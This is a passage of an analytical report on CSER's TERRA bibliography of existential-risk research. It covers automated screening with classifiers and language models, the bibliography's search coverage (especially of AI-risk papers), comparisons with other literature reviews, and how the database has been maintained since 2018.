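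Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) directly compared trained classifiers with a language model on six medical reviews in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*. They trained four simple classifiers on 70% of each review's papers, then tested these and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the rest. Their human benchmark was a published estimate that single reviewers achieve 86% recall and 79% specificity. On average, the language model matched the human recall but rejected fewer of the irrelevant papers. Three of the four classifiers had higher specificity than the human benchmark but lower recall. Aigner and colleagues recommended trained classifiers for extending existing reviews where mistakes are not critical, which is close to what TERRA does each month. They suggested using language models alongside human reviewers, partly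 because these models can give reasons for each decision.

CSER wrote on an undated page, online by September 2025, that there was some evidence that language models might improve both precision and recall, as Shackelford and colleagues had asked for. But it felt that "it may be too soon for them to be adopted for this purpose", and wanted such tools to be assessed and introduced responsibly.

The 2026 studies support this caution if adoption means letting a language model reject papers that nobody else will read. The gaze review is a better guide here than the medical ones because TERRA's criteria require judgement about what a paper is "really about". In that review, even the best run missed 16% of the papers known to be eligible. The studies give much less reason to avoid using language models to suggest extra papers. Volunteers check the suggestions anyway, so a bad one would only waste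 a little of their reading time.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Huotala and colleagues paid about $12 per review to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, or less than a cent per paper. For under $100, CSER could run a similar model on all 10,001 publications that volunteers had rated by August 2018 and compare it with the classifier on the same test papers. Deciding what counts as a correct answer would be harder. Where assessors split evenly on a paper, any answer would contradict half of them, so a fair test would need papers that several experienced assessors had decided on together.

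## What the bibliography covers and how it has been maintained

### Growth of the literature

TERRA's search results show roughly how the literature has grown. Shackelford and colleagues counted the results by year of publication from 1978 to 2017, then fitted one curve to all the results and another to those that at least one assessor had rated relevant. The curves give about a dozen results for 1978 and 625 for 2017, with roughly 130 of the 2017 results relevant. The figure of 130 is an underestimate because assessors had not yet rated 21% of the results. The trend should still be about right, because assessors saw publications in random order.

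Both curves are quadratic, although the paper calls this growth exponential. Exponential growth always takes the same time to double, while quadratic growth takes longer each time. The curve for all results doubles from about 177 in 1998 to 354 in 2007. Exponential growth at that rate would reach 708 in 2016, but the curve reaches only 595. The authors also noticed a rapid rise in publications after 2000 and a rapid fall after 2010, which neither kind of curve can show. They called this surprising and did not explain it.

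The counts also depend on the search. The database grew by 4,045 publications between CSER's call for volunteers in October 2017 and the end of August 2018. That is more than six times the curve's figure for all of 2017, so a broader search is a more likely cause than a burst of new research. The paper also doesn't compare the growth with that of Scopus as a whole, so it can't show whether researchers were paying more attention to catastrophe or publishing more on every subject.

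For TERRA's volunteers, the falling share of relevant results matters more. Between 1998 and 2017 the yearly number of results rose by about 450 on the fitted curves, while the yearly number of relevant ones rose by only about 80. People therefore had to read more papers to find each useful one. The everyday phrases among the search terms are probably part of the cause. CSER's *All publications*, a list on TERRA's website, has a 2016 chapter on terrorism as an "existential threat" and a 2020 paper called *Scrolling for data or doom during COVID-19?*

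This list almost certainly holds everything the search returns, whatever the assessors thought of it. CSER lists a survey of cold clumps of gas in our galaxy, a paper on the evolution of radiolarians (microscopic sea creatures), and an astrophysics paper whose title ends with "Evidence for Global Collapse". It is hard to imagine an assessor voting for any of these, so they are evidence of a loose search, not of poor judgement by the assessors. A paper's presence on the list therefore doesn't mean that anyone has rated it.

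### What Scopus leaves out

Shackelford and colleagues used Scopus because it was the only database they could search automatically. Scopus consists mainly of journal articles, and they warned that it lacks many books and popular texts, including *Our Final Century* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders. CSER does list some such works, including Julian Cribb's 2016 book *Surviving the 21st Century* and a 2010 article from the magazine *The New Republic* on nine scenarios for an imminent apocalypse.

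Missing books are a serious gap in this field. Jehn and colleagues used citations and a relevance score to find its most prominent works. They named one paper, Bostrom's 2002 article introducing the term "existential risk", and two books, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. They added that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, had more citations than any of the three.

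CSER's published methods don't mention preprints (papers posted online before or instead of being published in a journal), reports from AI companies or posts on internet forums. The online list suggests that TERRA misses most of this material. All 90 entries on nine of its pages list a journal, magazine, book or set of conference proceedings as their source. These pages are not a random sample, but if TERRA regularly picked up preprints, at least one would probably appear there. A preprint can still be added later if a journal or conference publishes it.

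The original reason for using only Scopus no longer holds. OpenAlex, the catalogue that Jehn and colleagues searched, is free and allows automated searches, and they describe its scope as similar to Scopus's. In September 2025 CSER was still searching only Scopus but planned to add databases such as Web of Science. CSER also invites readers, on its *Contact Us* page, to email it about publications that should be in the bibliography, but it doesn't say how many it has added this way.

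### How well TERRA covers AI risk

These gaps probably affect AI more than older subjects such as asteroid impacts, because a lot of AI safety research appears first, or only, as preprints, company reports and forum posts. TERRA also treats AI as one tag within a general search, and CSER's search terms do not include "artificial intelligence", "AI safety", "alignment" or "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). Assessors therefore see an AI paper only if it uses one of the general terms for catastrophe or cites a work that has one in its title.

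*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, would match the published search terms because its abstract contains the phrase "AI catastrophic risks". Its title alone would not match, because "AI" separates "catastrophic" from "risks". The search term is singular, but plurals appear to count, since CSER lists a paper called *On measuring and profiling catastrophic risks*. The AI paper is a preprint, so the search would find it only if Scopus includes it.

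*On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) is a less certain case. It argues that people have a limited capacity for worry, and that vivid stories about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, may use up concern that climate change deserves. TERRA's criteria welcome comparisons between risks, so an assessor would have good reason to include the paper. But "extinction threats" doesn't match the search terms "human extinction" or "existential threat", and the abstract's "extinction stories" and "threats to humanity" don't match any search term either. Unless a search term appears elsewhere in the abstract or keywords, TERRA would have to find the paper through its references.

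That route depends on the titles of the works a paper cites. Citing *Global Catastrophic Risks* would be enough, because the title contains "catastrophic risk". So would citing *The Precipice* with its subtitle, *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*. But the title *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* contains none of the eight phrases, so TERRA could miss a paper that draws heavily on the best-known book about AI catastrophe.

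*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a slightly older preprint, would probably also depend on its references to reach the assessors, because its abstract describes "systemic risks", "large-scale threats" and "loss of control", none of which is a search term. The paper started from 1,781 documents, analysed 86 of them and identified 13 categories of risk. If it did reach the assessors, they might well disagree about it, because the categories range from structural discrimination to loss of control, and only some of them necessarily involve a catastrophe on the scale that TERRA requires.

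Papers can get in without a matching title. CSER's online list includes a 2011 paper, *Would a super-intelligent AI necessarily be (super-) conscious?*, which must have matched through its abstract, keywords or references. On one page of ten more recent entries, four concern AI: one with "Existential Risk" in its title, an article on AI and human evolution, a study of military video games, and a book on neural networks and brain research. Assessors would probably reject at least the last two.

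TERRA is therefore better at finding discussions of AI catastrophe than at finding technical work meant to prevent it. A paper on detecting deception in language models might help reduce the risk, but if it never mentions catastrophe, the keyword search will miss it and the inclusion criteria will rule it out. This limit is reasonable for a bibliography of existential risk, but someone reviewing AI safety would also need to search elsewhere.

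CSER has long planned a separate search for each risk, with its own search terms, as described on its methods page. It also promises a bibliography for AI on its website, but in November 2025 that was still "to be announced".

Other groups have since begun organizing the literature on AI risk in different ways. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogues risks instead of papers. Its compilers extract descriptions of risks from existing frameworks and classify them by cause and subject, so a single paper can supply many entries. Readers can use it to see which risks people have described, but TERRA is better suited to finding the literature on a particular risk.

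MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the repository, is also working on a narrower review, *Solving the Right Problem*, with two non-profits, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute. The review is collecting explanations of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and its team asks experts to name sources its systematic search has missed. TERRA's developers did something similar when they checked their keywords against an older bibliography, but that bibliography stopped at 2013, before most of the current research on AI risk was published.

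### A map made from shared references

Jehn and colleagues studied the same field differently, using the references that documents share. The table compares their review with TERRA as it stood when its main results were published.

| | TERRA, August 2018 | Jehn and colleagues, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Scopus | OpenAlex |
| Search | 29 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords; 8 of them also in references | 2 phrases in titles, abstracts and any available full text |
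| Documents found | 12,635 | 3,437 |
| Documents kept | 2,313 | 1,105 |
| Test of relevance | At least one vote for the individual paper | Enough shared references, then a judgement on the whole cluster |
| Grouping | Ten risk tags, several of which can apply to one paper | Ten clusters, with each paper in one |

This method, called bibliographic coupling, gives a shared reference more weight when the cited work is rarely cited. A work cited by only two documents in the collection adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them, while a work cited by a hundred adds only 1/100 to each link. Without this adjustment, a few widely cited classics would make the whole field look alike.

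Some of the ten clusters correspond to TERRA's tags, including AI, climate change and pandemics. Others, such as governance, transhumanism, and global resilience and food security, do not. The governance cluster is useful because TERRA has no tag for that subject. Nuclear war did not form its own cluster, although researchers have studied it for decades, so a reader who looked only at the clusters could overlook it. TERRA's volunteers can tag papers on it under war or terrorism.

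AI had the most papers, with climate change a close second. But these figures measure how often researchers use two phrases. Jehn and colleagues noted that the body of research relevant to these risks is much larger than the body of research that names them. Scholars of nuclear war, for instance, may have less reason to use the phrase "existential risk" than scholars of AI.

In the review, authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and about 75% of the authors were men, judging by their first names. TERRA was not designed for this kind of analysis, but its records include authors. For example, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used TERRA's curated list to identify the 25 researchers who have published the most papers on existential risk.

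Jehn and colleagues found that the literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a dip in 2020 that they thought Covid-19 might explain. Some of these documents mention the risks only in passing, so the researchers compared the trend with that of the papers people had rated relevant for TERRA. They reported that the two trends were similar, which makes it less likely that passing mentions alone produced the growth.

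However, the two sources aren't fully independent, because TERRA's search also includes "existential risk", a phrase that has become more popular. Both could show growth partly because researchers started using new words for old subjects. The result is also hard to reconcile with the rapid fall after 2010 that Shackelford and colleagues described. Some of the difference may come from the search terms, since TERRA's include many older and more general phrases. A count of TERRA's relevant papers by year, up to the present and with the same search terms throughout, would help settle the matter.

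### Upkeep since 2017

Keeping TERRA up to date requires a working search, people to rate the results and occasional retraining of the classifier. The evidence is strongest for the search. The monthly emails to assessors began in November 2017, when the site was at x-risk.net, and CSER had moved it to terra.cser.ac.uk by April 2020. The online list includes at least sixteen publications from 2022 or later. One is a chapter that CSER lists as part of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the 2024 book that reprinted the TERRA paper, so the search must have been running in 2024 or later. None of the 90 entries is dated after 2024.

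The public digests stopped much earlier. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* links to 17 of them, covering every month from July 2019 to January 2021 except August and October 2019. They contain 128 papers in total, with between two and 21 in each digest. These were selections, so the small numbers don't mean the search was finding little. For example, in *6 Recent Publications on Existential Risk (Sep 2020 update)* (2020), CSER chose papers on ethics, nuclear war, biodiversity and the economics of climate change, and none on AI.

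No later digest appears on CSER's list, but in November 2025 TERRA's home page advertised monthly updates "from June 2019 to today". The emails to subscribers may have continued after the public digests ended, but CSER has not published them.

It is harder to tell whether people are still rating papers. In the 2024 reprint, an introductory note to the chapter by Shackelford and colleagues says that CSER continues to maintain and update TERRA, and invites readers to help train the algorithm. It adds that the researchers behind another chapter had used the database. But neither the note nor the website gives a count of assessors or ratings more recent than August 2018. In 2017 new volunteers could register on the site and start classifying at once, but by November 2025 CSER was asking them to email first.

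The last retraining CSER has reported was on 28 August 2018. CSER may have retrained the classifier since without reporting it. If it hasn't, the classifier's training predates ChatGPT, and it may do worse on papers about newer AI systems. CSER could check this easily by having several assessors rate a sample of recent AI papers and comparing their ratings with the classifier's predictions.

The site was still online on 17 November 2025, and the bibliography could be downloaded. Researchers using it now should check the publication dates in the download before relying on it for recent work, and search separately for anything published after 2024.
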